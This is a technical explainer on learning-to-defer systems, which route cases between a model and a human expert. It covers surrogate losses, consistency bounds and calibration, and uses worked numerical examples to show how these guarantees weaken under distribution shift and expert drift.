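# How deferral guarantees break under distribution shift and changing human experts

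## What a deferral system promises

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either lets a model decide a case or hands it to a human expert. Developers train the model together with the rule that makes this choice. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the current example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. They expect something similar in radiology, with a model as a triage tool beside the radiologist.

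Work on abstention, begun by Chow in 1957, lets a classifier decline to answer but doesn't specify who answers instead. Learning to defer passes those cases to an expert, whose mistakes count towards the system's error. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) point out in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that removing the expert's loss from the training objective brings back the abstention problem. To include that loss, developers need the expert's answers on the training cases as well as the correct answers.

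### The combined error and the rule that minimises it

Write x for the features of a case, y for its right answer and m for the expert's answer. The model, or classifier, h turns x into an answer h(x). The deferral rule r, which many papers call the rejector, gives 0 when the model should answer and 1 when the expert should. The combined error of the pair is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

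Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases, correct answers and expert answers. At most one of the two terms is nonzero for any case, so L is the share of cases that the system as a whole gets wrong.

The choice on one x does not constrain the choice on another, so the best rule minimizes the chance of error at each x separately. If the model answers, it does best to give the most probable label, and its chance of error is 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of that label. If the expert answers, the chance of error is 1 − a(x), where a(x) is the probability that the expert is right on cases with these features. Deferring is therefore at least as good as letting the model answer when a(x) ≥ p(x). On a tie, Mozannar and Sontag defer, while Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated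 and Consistent Learning to Defer*, leave the case with the model.

An expert can beat p(x), even though p(x) belongs to the best possible classifier, because that classifier uses only x and the expert may have information that the model never received.

In practice, consulting the expert may have a cost c, and the model may already exist, with only the deferral rule left to train. Soen and colleagues give the optimal rule for both variations at once, under which the system defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. For a fixed model, that model's accuracy replaces p(x).

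Now take a service where four cases in five are easy, and each case has two possible answers.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Model right | Expert right | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 85% | Model |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 85% | Expert |

If no classifier using these features could exceed 95% accuracy on the easy cases and 70% on the hard ones, the optimal deferral rule sends the hard cases to the expert and leaves the easy ones to the model. The system is then right on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 93% of cases, compared with 90% for the model alone and 85% for the expert alone. Coverage, the share of cases the model answers, is 80%. The whole gain over the model comes from the other 20%, where the expert is 15 points more accurate. Counting each consultation as 0.15 of an error would cancel that gain.

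### From an error count to a trainable loss

A neural network learns by small parameter adjustments that lower a loss. The combined error can't guide these adjustments, because a slight change in the parameters usually alters no decision and so leaves the error count unchanged. The count changes only in jumps, when a decision changes. Cao and colleagues add that minimising the combined error is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

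Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. The one that Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020 needs hardly any change to an ordinary classifier. A network for K classes gets one more output, "defer", as if deferral were a further class. The softmax function turns the K + 1 raw scores into positive numbers q that sum to one. On a training case with right answer y and expert answer m, the loss is

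−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, which is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The second term applies only when the expert was right, and it is small when the defer output is high. The network therefore learns plain classification from cases the expert got wrong. The two terms compete on cases the expert got right, because the outputs must sum to one.

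Why this competition ends at the right rule takes only a few lines. Fix x and average the loss over right answers and expert answers. Each log q(y) then carries the weight P(y | x), and log q(defer) carries the weight a(x). The class weights add up to one, so all the weights together add up to 1 + a(x). A weighted sum of this form is smallest when every output equals its share of the total weight:

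q(y) = P(y | x) / (1 + a(x)),  q(defer) = a(x) / (1 + a(x)).

Both have the same denominator, so the defer output is the largest exactly when a(x) is at least p(x), up to ties. This is the optimal deferral rule. On a hard case in the example, the weights 0.70, 0.30 and 0.85 become outputs of about 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46, and the system defers. On an easy case, the outputs are about 0.51, 0.03 and 0.46, and the model answers.

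### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag's theorem is that their loss is convex in the scores, lies above the combined error, and is consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, define consistency for a sequence of predictors. If the sequence's average surrogate loss approaches the lowest value that any function can reach, its combined error must also approach the lowest possible value, which is 7% in the example. Consistency therefore means reaching the best split between this model and this expert, however good or bad that split is.

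The phrase "any function" is the definition's weak spot because it lets training search through all measurable functions, which in practice means functions of any complexity, and a real network covers only some of them. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge this. They cite a result on ordinary classification with straight-line boundaries, which shows that if even the best line makes some errors, a line learned with a convex surrogate loss can have arbitrarily high error.

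One of their own experiments shows that the consistency guaranteed by the theorem can be the wrong property to ask for when the model class is poor. They generated data with two groups of cases, included an expert who was as good as possible on one group, and used models that could only draw linear boundaries. Over 200 trials, the consistent loss did no better than a simple baseline that trains one model for the task and another for the expert's correctness and compares their confidence. A reweighted version, which drops the classification term wherever the expert is right, beat the baseline by 6.39 percentage points on average, but Verma and Nalisnick (2022) note in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that any such reweighting destroys consistency.

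The consistent loss did much better with a flexible network. Mozannar and Sontag trained a system on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew five of the classes. It reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for the two-model baseline.

Training on finite data also weakens the guarantee. For two-class problems, Mozannar and Sontag bound the error of a system that minimises the number of errors on its training cases. One term of the bound is as large as if the sample contained only half as many cases as the expert got wrong. If the expert errs on 15% of 1,000 training cases, the effective sample size for that term is 75.

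### Bounds for the models people actually use

Later work studies what remains of the guarantee when training searches only a limited class H of models. Realizable consistency requires that if some model and rule in H make no errors, minimising the surrogate loss over H also gives zero error. Mao and colleagues recount that the early deferral losses lacked this property. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) introduced a family of losses that has both this property and ordinary consistency. Realizable consistency is still of little use to a service with an irreducible error of 7%, because it applies only where zero error is achievable.

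A consistency bound applies to any distribution and puts a number on the guarantee. Write err(h) for the combined error of a system h from the class and err(H) for the lowest error in the class, and sur(h) and sur(H) for the same quantities under the surrogate loss. The bound has the form

err(h) − err(H) + gap(err) ≤ Γ( sur(h) − sur(H) + gap(sur) ),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. Each gap is a minimizability gap. To get it, take the lowest average loss that any single member of H achieves, and subtract the average one would get by picking the best member of H afresh for every case.

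Suppose H holds just two systems, one that never defers and has an error of 10%, and one that always defers and has an error of 15%. The best single choice gives 10%. Choosing the better system for each case would give 5% on easy cases and 15% on hard ones, an average of 7%, so the gap is three points. If the second system is removed, both methods give 10% and the gap is zero, although the remaining system is as far from the optimum as before. The gap measures only how far the members of a class have to trade one case off against another. The overall weakness of the class is measured by the approximation error, which is the distance between the best member of the class and the best function of any kind.

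*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) argues that bounds with the gap can often be more favourable than bounds built on the approximation error. The gap is never larger than the approximation error, and it is zero when H contains all functions. For a restricted class it is generally positive, so Γ(gap(sur)) remains on the right-hand side of the bound even after perfect training, when sur(h) equals sur(H), and more data will not remove it. Computing the gap exactly requires the true probabilities P(y | x), which are unknown for real tasks.

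The shape of Γ determines how strong a guarantee a small surrogate loss gives. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, prove a bound with Γ(u) = 2√(C·u) for a standard loss that trains only the routing, where C is the largest possible cost of a decision. With C = 1, guaranteeing at most one percentage point of extra error requires a surrogate loss within 0.000025 of its minimum. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, prove a linear bound. For two classifiers and two labels its factor is 2, so the same guarantee requires a surrogate loss within 0.005 of its minimum. The two figures are not on the same scale because the losses differ. Liu, Regol and colleagues also study a system in which every decision-maker is a model under training, unlike a human expert.

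### Estimating how good the expert is

For a loss to be consistent, only the comparison between p(x) and a(x) has to be correct. Anyone deciding whether to trust the expert with a deferred case also needs a reliable estimate of a(x), the expert's chance of being right. This estimate should be calibrated, meaning that the expert is right on 70% of the cases where the system estimates a 70% chance. Formally, an estimate t(x) is calibrated if P(m = y | t(x) = c) = c for every confidence level c.

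Solving the 2020 loss's defer-output formula for a(x) gives the estimate a(x) = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)). At the exact optimum, this estimate is correct, and an output of 0.459 in the example gives back 0.85. But the fraction has no upper limit, so an output of 0.50 gives an expert accuracy of 100%, and 0.60 gives 150%. Near the correct value, each point of error in the output becomes about 3.4 points of error in the estimate.

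Verma and Nalisnick found that trained networks do enter this region. They simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the others. The estimated accuracy exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped those values at 100%, the calibration error, which is the average distance between stated confidence and actual frequency, was 7.58%. Their one-vs-all loss fixes the problem by treating each output as a separate yes-or-no problem instead of having the outputs compete. It estimates a(x) by passing the defer score through its own sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The calibration error fell to 3.01%. The new loss is also consistent, and accuracy was comparable or better across their tasks. However, the class probabilities no longer have to sum to one.

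Cao and colleagues showed that the fault lies in the symmetry of the 2020 loss, not in softmax. The loss treats the defer option exactly as it treats a class, but class probabilities must sum to one, whereas the expert's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1. Their theorem shows that every consistent loss built from a symmetric one in this way has an unbounded natural estimate of a(x), and that any bounded estimate is only a modified version of it. They kept softmax for the classes alone and used a separate bounded function for the expert's accuracy, which restores valid estimates and keeps the loss consistent.

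Calibration is still a weak property, because it only concerns averages over groups of cases. In the example, the model is right on 90% of cases, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence on every case. A rule that compared this 90% with the expert's 85% would never defer, and the system would miss the three points that deferral was meant to add.

### Several experts

Much of the work of 2026 concerns systems that choose among several experts. In these systems, the shared denominator 1 + a(x) becomes one plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies, which causes a new difficulty. With ten experts at 85%, the denominator is 9.5, and on an easy case the outputs for the right and wrong labels shrink to 0.10 and 0.005. The right label still scores higher, but the difference a network has to learn has fallen from 0.49 to under 0.10. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao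 and colleagues (2026) observed the damage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As they added simulated specialists in different dog breeds, each of whom could only help an ideal system, the trained system became less accurate. Their remedy rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that training has the side effect of pushing down the scores of all the other correct experts, so a rare specialist may never get a case. Their system entirely separates classification from scoring the experts, with a softmax for the classes and an independent sigmoid for each expert. With 32 largely redundant simulated experts on CIFAR-10, it was right on 91.9% of the images. The multi-expert form of the 2020 loss reached 71.2%, far below the 90.8%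 of the model working alone. With answers from 20 human annotators per image, the difference was much smaller, 96.2% against 95.6%. Redundant simulated experts are close to the worst case for the older loss, so the benefit in an ordinary deployment is probably closer to the one seen with human annotators.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another failure of this kind, in which a router sends nearly everything to the expert who is best most of the time and overlooks the specialists. The paper's loss function gives each expert a separate safety margin.

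### Where the theorem assumes one fixed distribution

Suppose (x, y) follows a distribution P, and the expert's answer m follows a distribution M given (x, y). Under the 2020 theorem, the classifier h and deferral rule r that together minimize the average surrogate loss match the best classifier and the optimal deferral rule at every x. Four parts of this theorem each require something to stay fixed.

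| Part of the statement | What it holds fixed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x follows P | How often each kind of case occurs | 80% easy, 20% hard |
| y given x follows P | The right answer for a given case, and so p(x) | 95% and 70% |
| m given (x, y) follows M | The expert's way of answering, and so a(x) | 85% on both kinds |
| One average for both losses | Training and use share the same P and M | The promised 93% |

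The wording of later theorems can hide the last row. Montreuil and colleagues state the bound for their separated loss "for any distribution", and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) likewise starts from a surrogate that is consistent for every joint distribution of the data. A developer may pick any distribution at the outset, but the same one must then apply to both sides of the inequality. If the distribution changes, a surrogate loss measured on last year's cases still bounds only last year's error.

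The refinements of 2026 mostly keep the original theorem's assumption that the expert is fixed. Cortes and colleagues use only fixed, pre-trained models as experts. In their paper on adaptive inference, Liu and colleagues describe learning to defer as training the classifier and the deferral rule while "the experts are fixed".

Mozannar and Sontag also assume that the training cases are independent draws from P. For the 93% to hold in use, new cases must come from P as well, which excludes cases from someone who studies the deferral rule and then chooses what to submit. M does not depend on the date, the expert's identity, the workload or r, even though r determines how many cases the expert has to handle in a day and how hard they are.

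## Working out which assumption has changed and what it costs

New patients, a new disease or a tired radiologist can each lower a deferral system's accuracy, and each needs a different repair. To tell them apart, split the joint distribution of a case x, its right answer y and the expert's answer m into three factors:

P(x, y, m) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(m | x, y).

The joint distribution of cases, right answers and expert answers always factors into the case mix, the right answer given the case, and the expert's answer given both. Each factor can change while the other two stay the same.

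| Change | What moves | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital with sicker patients | How often each case occurs | p(x) and a(x) stay, but hard cases are more common |
| New disease variant | The right answer given the case | p(x) moves, and usually a(x) as well |
| Tired reader | The expert's answer | a(x) falls and may recover |
| New reader | The expert's answer | a(x) jumps to the newcomer's level |
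| Input altered to fool the model | How often each case occurs, and often the right answer given the case | Familiar features come with unfamiliar right answers |

Real events don't fit neatly into the rows. A new hospital may also record diseases differently, which changes the right answer for the same features. An altered scan of a sick patient still has the same right answer, but if its features now resemble those of healthy patients, a larger share of patients with those features are sick than before.

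The disease variant usually moves a(x) because the expert's accuracy depends on two of the factors:

a(x) = Σ P(y | x) · P(m = y | x, y), summed over the possible right answers y.

Suppose that on the hard cases in the example, the expert is right 91% of the time when the model's answer is correct and 71% of the time when it isn't. The model is correct on 70% of these cases, so the expert's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.91 + 0.30 × 0.71 = 85%. If the disease then changes so that the model is correct on 90% of them, the expert's accuracy rises to 89%, even though neither the model nor the expert has changed. The model is now more accurate than the expert and should take over these cases.

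Which factor changes also depends on what x contains. If the records leave out severity, a shift toward sicker patients with the same recorded features appears as a change in the right answer for a given x, not in the case mix. Similarly, if a reader tires in the same way every day, the distribution over cases, times and answers is stable, and the reader seems to drift only when x leaves out the time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the deferral rule depend on the time as well as the case.

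Some changes affect none of the three factors. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the best expert for a case may be unavailable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with a queue, where the optimal threshold for deferring depends on the time and the backlog. The right choice for a case can then change within an hour even if both accuracies stay the same.

### Locating the change

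For an ordinary predictor, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use an exact division of the change in average error. Write e₀(x) and e₁(x) for the average error on cases with features x before and after the change. Then

change in error = [ average of e₀ over new cases − average of e₀ over old cases ] + average of (e₁ − e₀) over new cases.

The bracket is the effect of the case mix, and the last term is the effect of changed right answers.

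In a deferral system, the last term also includes any change in the expert, so the operator has to split it further. On cases the model answers, the expert plays no part, so all of e₁ − e₀ comes from changes in the right answers. On deferred cases, the operator can check whether the expert's accuracy has changed for each right answer. If the 91% and 71% above still hold but the overall figure has moved, the expert answers as before and the disease has changed.

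A small drop in average accuracy can hide a harmful drop for some group of patients. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting hospital readmission that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. They test whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size, once for changes in the case mix and once for changes in the right answers. If it has, they run a second round of tests to find variables that could explain the drop. A domain expert sets the minimum size and the tolerance beforehand, because staff who get alarms about negligible changes start ignoring the alarms. For deferral, the obvious subgroups to test first are the cases the model keeps and the cases it hands over.

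The formula fails when the new hospital sends a kind of case the old one never had, because nobody has measured e₀ for such cases. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare right answers only on cases common to both settings. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and give the most weight to cases it can't tell apart. This gives separate figures for familiar but difficult cases that have become more common, for changed right answers on shared cases, and for poor performance on unfamiliar cases.

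Their example is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was developed, and 61% in Maryland. If accuracy drops only because Maryland has more people whose employment the model predicts poorly in both states, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If people with the same recorded features have different chances of employment in the two states, the developer needs new labels from Maryland or additional features. If Maryland has groups that are rare in West Virginia, the developer should survey those groups.

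### Unavoidable loss and regret

Suppose the expert's accuracy in the running example falls from 85% to 65% on both kinds of case, and nothing else changes. The old rule still sends the hard cases to the expert, so the system is right on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 89% of cases, four percentage points below the promised 93%.

The model is now the better choice on both kinds of case, so the best new rule never defers, and it reaches 90% accuracy. Retraining the rule can therefore recover at most one of the four lost points. That point is regret, the accuracy lost by keeping the old rule when a better one exists. The other three are unavoidable loss, the fall in the best accuracy that any rule could achieve. The service can regain them only if the expert recovers or it finds a better one.

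These two losses are easy to confuse, partly because research on abstention classifies losses differently. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) puts distribution shift among the losses that better engineering can reduce and treats only the noise in the right answers as irreducible. That division doesn't apply to deferral, because the expert contributed information that the model never had. When the expert stops contributing it, engineering the deferral rule can't recover it.

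Regret must also be measured against a stated benchmark. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) compares a predictor with the best one for the new environment. It finds that predictors relying on unstable relationships do better near the training conditions but much worse far from them. The same trade-off appears in the example. Never deferring gives 90% whatever happens to the expert. The old rule gives more than 90% as long as the expert stays above 70% on hard cases, but only 86% if the expert is at 50%.

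The table below applies four changes to the original example, one at a time. Its benchmark is the best routing between the existing model and expert.

| Change | Old rule | Best new routing | Unavoidable loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases double to 40% | 91% | 91% | 2 points | 0 |
| Expert falls to 65% on all cases | 89% | 90% | 3 points | 1 point |
| Model falls to 75% on easy cases | 77% | 85% | 8 points | 8 points |
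| Expert rises to 99% on easy cases | 93% | 96.2% | None | 3.2 points |

Doubling the hard cases causes no regret because the optimal decision on a case doesn't depend on how common the case is.

In the third row, a new variant makes the model wrong more often on easy cases, while the expert stays at 85%. This is much worse than an equal fall in the expert's accuracy because it affects 80% of cases. A rule that relies on the model's confidence may not react at all. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies a small model that can pass cases to a second one, lists this as a failure mode, since the confidence may describe the training data well but the new cases badly. If retraining on new labels could lift the model above 75%, more of the 16 lost points would count as regret against that stronger benchmark.

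An operator who watches only accuracy would miss the change in the last row. The system is still right on 93% of cases, as guaranteed, but a better rule would gain 3.2 points. Because the model answers all the easy cases, the system collects no expert answers on them that would reveal the improvement.

### A bound on the regret when the expert changes

If one expert's accuracy changes from a(x) to a′(x) while the case mix and the correct answers stay fixed, how much worse can the old optimal rule perform than the new one?

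If a(x) and a′(x) lie on the same side of p(x), both rules make the same choice and the regret at x is zero. That leaves two ways for the order to flip:

- The expert was at least as good as the model and is now worse, so a(x) ≥ p(x) > a′(x). The old rule wrongly defers and loses p(x) − a′(x). Since p(x) is no larger than a(x), this is at most a(x) − a′(x).
- The expert was worse and is now at least as good, so a(x) < p(x) ≤ a′(x). The old rule wrongly keeps the case and loses a′(x) − p(x), which is less than a′(x) − a(x).

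Averaging over cases gives

regret ≤ E[ |a′(x) − a(x)| ].

In the example, the bound is 20 points and the true regret is 1 point. The 19-point difference has two sources. On the easy cases, the expert was already worse than the model, so the fall changes no decision. This accounts for 0.80 × 20 = 16 points. On the hard cases, the first 15 points of the fall only use up the expert's lead over the model, which accounts for the other 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, the unavoidable loss from before. Only the last 5 points of the fall put the expert behind the model, so the true regret is 0.20 × 5 = 1 point.

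The bound is tight when the expert and the model were equally accurate on every case that changes and the change makes the old choice wrong. If the expert had matched the model at 70% on hard cases, with ties going to the expert, and had then fallen to 50% on those cases alone, both the regret and the bound would be 0.20 × 20 = 4 points. But deferring those cases gained nothing even before the drop. Where deferral gains a lot, drift has to erase the expert's large lead over the model before deferring becomes the wrong choice.

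An expert's accuracy can vary widely without changing the deferral decision. Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist whose accuracy moved between 69.5% and 88.5% over a working week, following a pattern from real radiology reports. This drift was too small to change the deferral decision, so they had to amplify it before they could compare their methods. They point out that tracking the expert's accuracy helps only if the drift changes whether the expert or the model is more accurate.

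The same reasoning applies to a system that learns while in use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves that such a system's total regret is the expected sum of the gaps between the better and the worse action over the rounds in which it takes the worse one. The system therefore needs accuracy estimates only precise enough to place each case on the correct side of the threshold.

With several experts, the bound on regret doubles. In the proof for their separated loss, Montreuil and colleagues bound the regret at x by twice the largest error in the estimated accuracies, and outdated accuracies can serve as the estimates. Suppose two experts are each 85% accurate and the model is less accurate than both. If one expert falls to 75% and the other rises to 95%, the old rule may still defer to the first and lose 20 points of accuracy on a case, although neither expert's accuracy changed by more than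 10 points.

### Why the theorem stays true and old data stop helping

The consistency theorem still holds after the expert changes. It applies to the old distribution, which no longer exists, and to the new one if someone measures the surrogate loss on that distribution.

In the example, with the expert at 65%, the minimum of the 2020 loss on a hard case moves from outputs of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46 to 0.42, 0.18 and 0.39, at which the model answers instead of deferring. On the new distribution, a network trained to the old minimum has a surrogate loss about 0.0144 above the new minimum. For one expert, the bound that Montreuil and colleagues quote for this loss limits the extra error to twice the square root of that excess. The excess is zero on the old distribution, so the bound guarantees no extra error there, but on the new one it allows 2 × √0.0144 = 0.24, or 24 points. The bound is still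 correct, since the true regret is one point, but it is too loose to use for running a service.

Training on more cases from the old period only brings the network closer to the old minimum. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) bounds the error of learning from the latest r observations by the sum of a statistical error and a drift error. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. The drift error is the distance between today's distribution and the average of the last r distributions, and including older observations can increase it.

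Old data can even do harm by hiding a drop in the expert's accuracy. Suppose a service estimates the expert's accuracy on hard cases by pooling 1,000 old cases, where the expert was 85% accurate, with new cases, where the expert is 65% accurate. The pooled estimate falls to the model's 70% only after 3,000 new cases, or 30,000 if there are 10,000 old ones. Used alone, 400 new cases give a standard error of about 2.4 points, small enough to detect the expert's five-point deficit.

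How much past data to use depends on how fast the data drifts, which is usually unknown. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the most recent data and keeps doubling the window until estimates from the longer and shorter windows differ by more than sampling noise would explain. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a negligible logarithmic term.

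Old data remain useful for any factor that has not changed. If only the expert has changed, past cases with their correct answers can still train the classifier, and only the expert's answers are out of date. Mou and colleagues rely on this when they assume a fixed classification task and let only the expert's accuracy vary over time. If the correct answers have changed, Cai and colleagues warn that existing data may be useless and new labels may be needed.

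Old expert answers can also become useful again when an earlier state returns, as when an expert alternates between rested and tired. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, study an average that changes S times over T observations but takes only M different values. Starting afresh after each change gives a cumulative error that grows like √(S·T), while perfectly reusing data from periods with the same average gives √(M·T). With 200 changes between two states, reuse could cut the error about tenfold.

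It is hard to tell which periods match. A system detects each change late and may miss short periods, so some answers the expert gave while tired end up in the record for the rested expert, and every reuse of that record repeats the bias. Gafni and colleagues therefore limit the total influence of each stored period. Their method achieves the full benefit, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of changes is at most about the square root of the number of observations. For 200 changes, that means roughly 40,000 observations of the expert.

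## When the mix of cases changes

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases, such as the arrival of sicker patients, while the right answer for a given case stays the same. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) studies the usual setting, where the developer has labelled cases from the old distribution and only unlabelled ones from the new. Deferral also needs the expert to answer a given case the same way as before.

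Under both conditions, p(x) and a(x) don't change, so the optimal deferral rule stays optimal for every case, as it did when the hard cases doubled.

Suppose the mix in the running example changes from 80% easy and 20% hard to 30% easy and 70% hard. The old rule still sends the hard cases to the expert, and the system is right on 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 88% of cases. That is five points below the promised 93%, but the loss is unavoidable because no other routing between this model and this expert does better. Deferrals also rise from 20% to 70% of cases, so a service with 1,000 cases a day now sends its expert 700 instead of 200. The system reaches 88% only if fatigue from the extra work doesn't lower the expert's accuracy.

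A service that caps its deferrals loses this protection. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that a cap works like a cost c for each consultation, where c is set to keep deferrals within the cap and the right c depends on the mix. A 20% cap doesn't lower accuracy on the old mix, but on the new mix the model has to decide hard cases that make up 50% of the total, and accuracy drops to 80.5%. Soen and colleagues note that developers commonly use validation data to set a threshold that defers a target percentage of cases. On a new mix, the same threshold defers a different percentage.

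### How much the regret can grow

A trained rule is rarely optimal, so we need to know how the shift changes its regret. The density ratio w(x) is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for easy cases and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for hard ones. Its largest value, B, is 3.5 here.

At each x, let ρ(x) be the extra chance of error from using the learned system instead of the optimal one. It is zero where both make the same choice, and a wrong choice costs the gap between a(x) and p(x). If the learned classifier is worse than the best possible one, that shortfall counts too. The regret is the average of ρ(x), which is never negative and doesn't change under covariate shift. The proof then takes two lines:

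regret on the new mix = E_old[ w(x) · ρ(x) ]
≤ B · E_old[ ρ(x) ] = B · regret on the old mix.

The bound is tight for a rule that never defers. Such a rule loses 15 points on every hard case, so its regret rises from 3 points to 10.5, exactly 3.5 times as much. A rule that always defers loses points on the easy cases instead, so its regret falls from 8 points to 3.

The factor B also applies to the consistency bounds. Under the square-root bound of Montreuil and colleagues, keeping the extra error below one point on the old mix required a surrogate loss within 0.000025 of its minimum. To guarantee the same on the new mix, the extra error on the old mix must stay below 1/3.5 of a point. Because of the square root, the surrogate loss must then be 3.5² = 12.25 times closer to its minimum, or within about 0.000002.

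Sometimes w(x) has no upper limit, for instance when the new cases spread more widely than the old ones and the ratio keeps growing towards the extremes. If the average of w(x)² over old cases is still a finite number V, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a weaker bound:

regret on the new mix ≤ √( V · regret on the old mix ).

So if a rule's regret on the old distribution approaches zero, its regret on the new one does too, but more slowly. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) proves a much tighter bound under stricter conditions. If the ratio grows only polynomially and extreme cases are rare enough, the excess error on the new distribution is at most the old excess error times a factor polynomial in a logarithm.

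### Calibrated scores that stop being calibrated

The model that reported 90% confidence on every case was perfectly calibrated on the old mix, and a deferral rule based on that score never deferred. On the new mix, the model is right on only 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 77.5% of cases, but it still reports 90% confidence, so the rule still never defers. Deferring every case would give 85% accuracy, so the service has a regret of 7.5 points relative to always deferring and 10.5 points relative to the optimal rule.

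The shift changes how much each kind of case counts in the average behind a score. Among new cases with score s, the model's accuracy is

E_old[ w(x) · p(x) | s ] / E_old[ w(x) | s ].

This equals the old accuracy only if w(x) and p(x) are uncorrelated within the group. A score stays calibrated under every change of mix only if all cases that share it have the same p(x), as with a model that reports 95% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones. On the old data, this model and one that always reports 90% both have zero calibration error, so a service can't tell from a calibration test which kind of score it has.

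The constant score also shows why the B-fold bound needs an unrestricted benchmark. A rule based only on this score can either never defer or always defer. Never deferring is better on the old mix, so its regret within this small class is zero. Multiplying that regret by 3.5 gives a bound of zero for the new mix, but never deferring is 7.5 points worse than always deferring there.

The proof breaks because it needs a benchmark that does at least as well on every case as the rule it is compared with. The best member of a restricted class is better only on average. Here it does better on easy cases and worse on hard ones, so a new mix can reverse its advantage. Much of the theory of covariate shift nevertheless measures excess error against the best member of the class on the new distribution. The bound still holds against the optimal rule. Of the resulting 10.5 points, three cannot be recovered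 by any rule that uses only the score, and the other 7.5 come from being stuck with the wrong option.

### Deferring on the model's confidence alone

Instead of training a deferral rule, many systems defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that this loses nothing when ranking cases by p(x) gives the same order as ranking them by p(x) − a(x). The two orders match if, for example, the expert is equally good on every case. Covariate shift changes neither ranking, so a rule based on the true p(x) would still work.

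But a network outputs only an estimate of p(x), and the estimate tends to be worst on unfamiliar inputs. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how this affects abstention in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half, so it abstained too rarely there. It could answer only 48% of the test questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered.

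They trained a small second model, partly on 1,600 examples from a third dataset, to predict whether the first model is right. This raised the share of answered questions to 56%. Training the second model on SQuAD alone gave 54%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict errors, and a smaller part from seeing some unfamiliar data. A perfect predictor of errors would have allowed 75%. The underlying model is old, but the method still applies to any system whose developers can collect labelled cases from another setting, even if it isn't the one where the system will be used.

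### Cases absent from training

No finite B exists for a kind of case that never occurred in training. Suppose such cases make up 10% of the new mix, and either the model is always right on them and the expert always wrong, or the reverse. The training data look the same in both situations, so a rule trained on that data sends these cases to the same place in both. In one of the situations, it gets all of them wrong and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy.

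What remains is a bound with an extra term. If ε is the share of unseen cases and B limits the density ratio on all the others, then

regret on the new mix ≤ B · regret on the old mix + ε.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested how 12 methods that predict a number with a 95% interval perform when the mix of cases changes, using seven engineering datasets. On randomly held-out data, the conformal methods, which set the interval's width from errors on held-out cases, captured the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as concrete older than any tested specimen, the average success rate of the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 40% and 75%.

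The twelfth method weights held-out cases by their density ratio and abstains when they carry too little information about the new case. It abstained on 85% of these points. On the concrete data, the few intervals it gave contained the true value only 67% of the time. A deferral rule that estimates p(x) and a(x) for unfamiliar cases has to extrapolate in the same way, although interval prediction is a different task.

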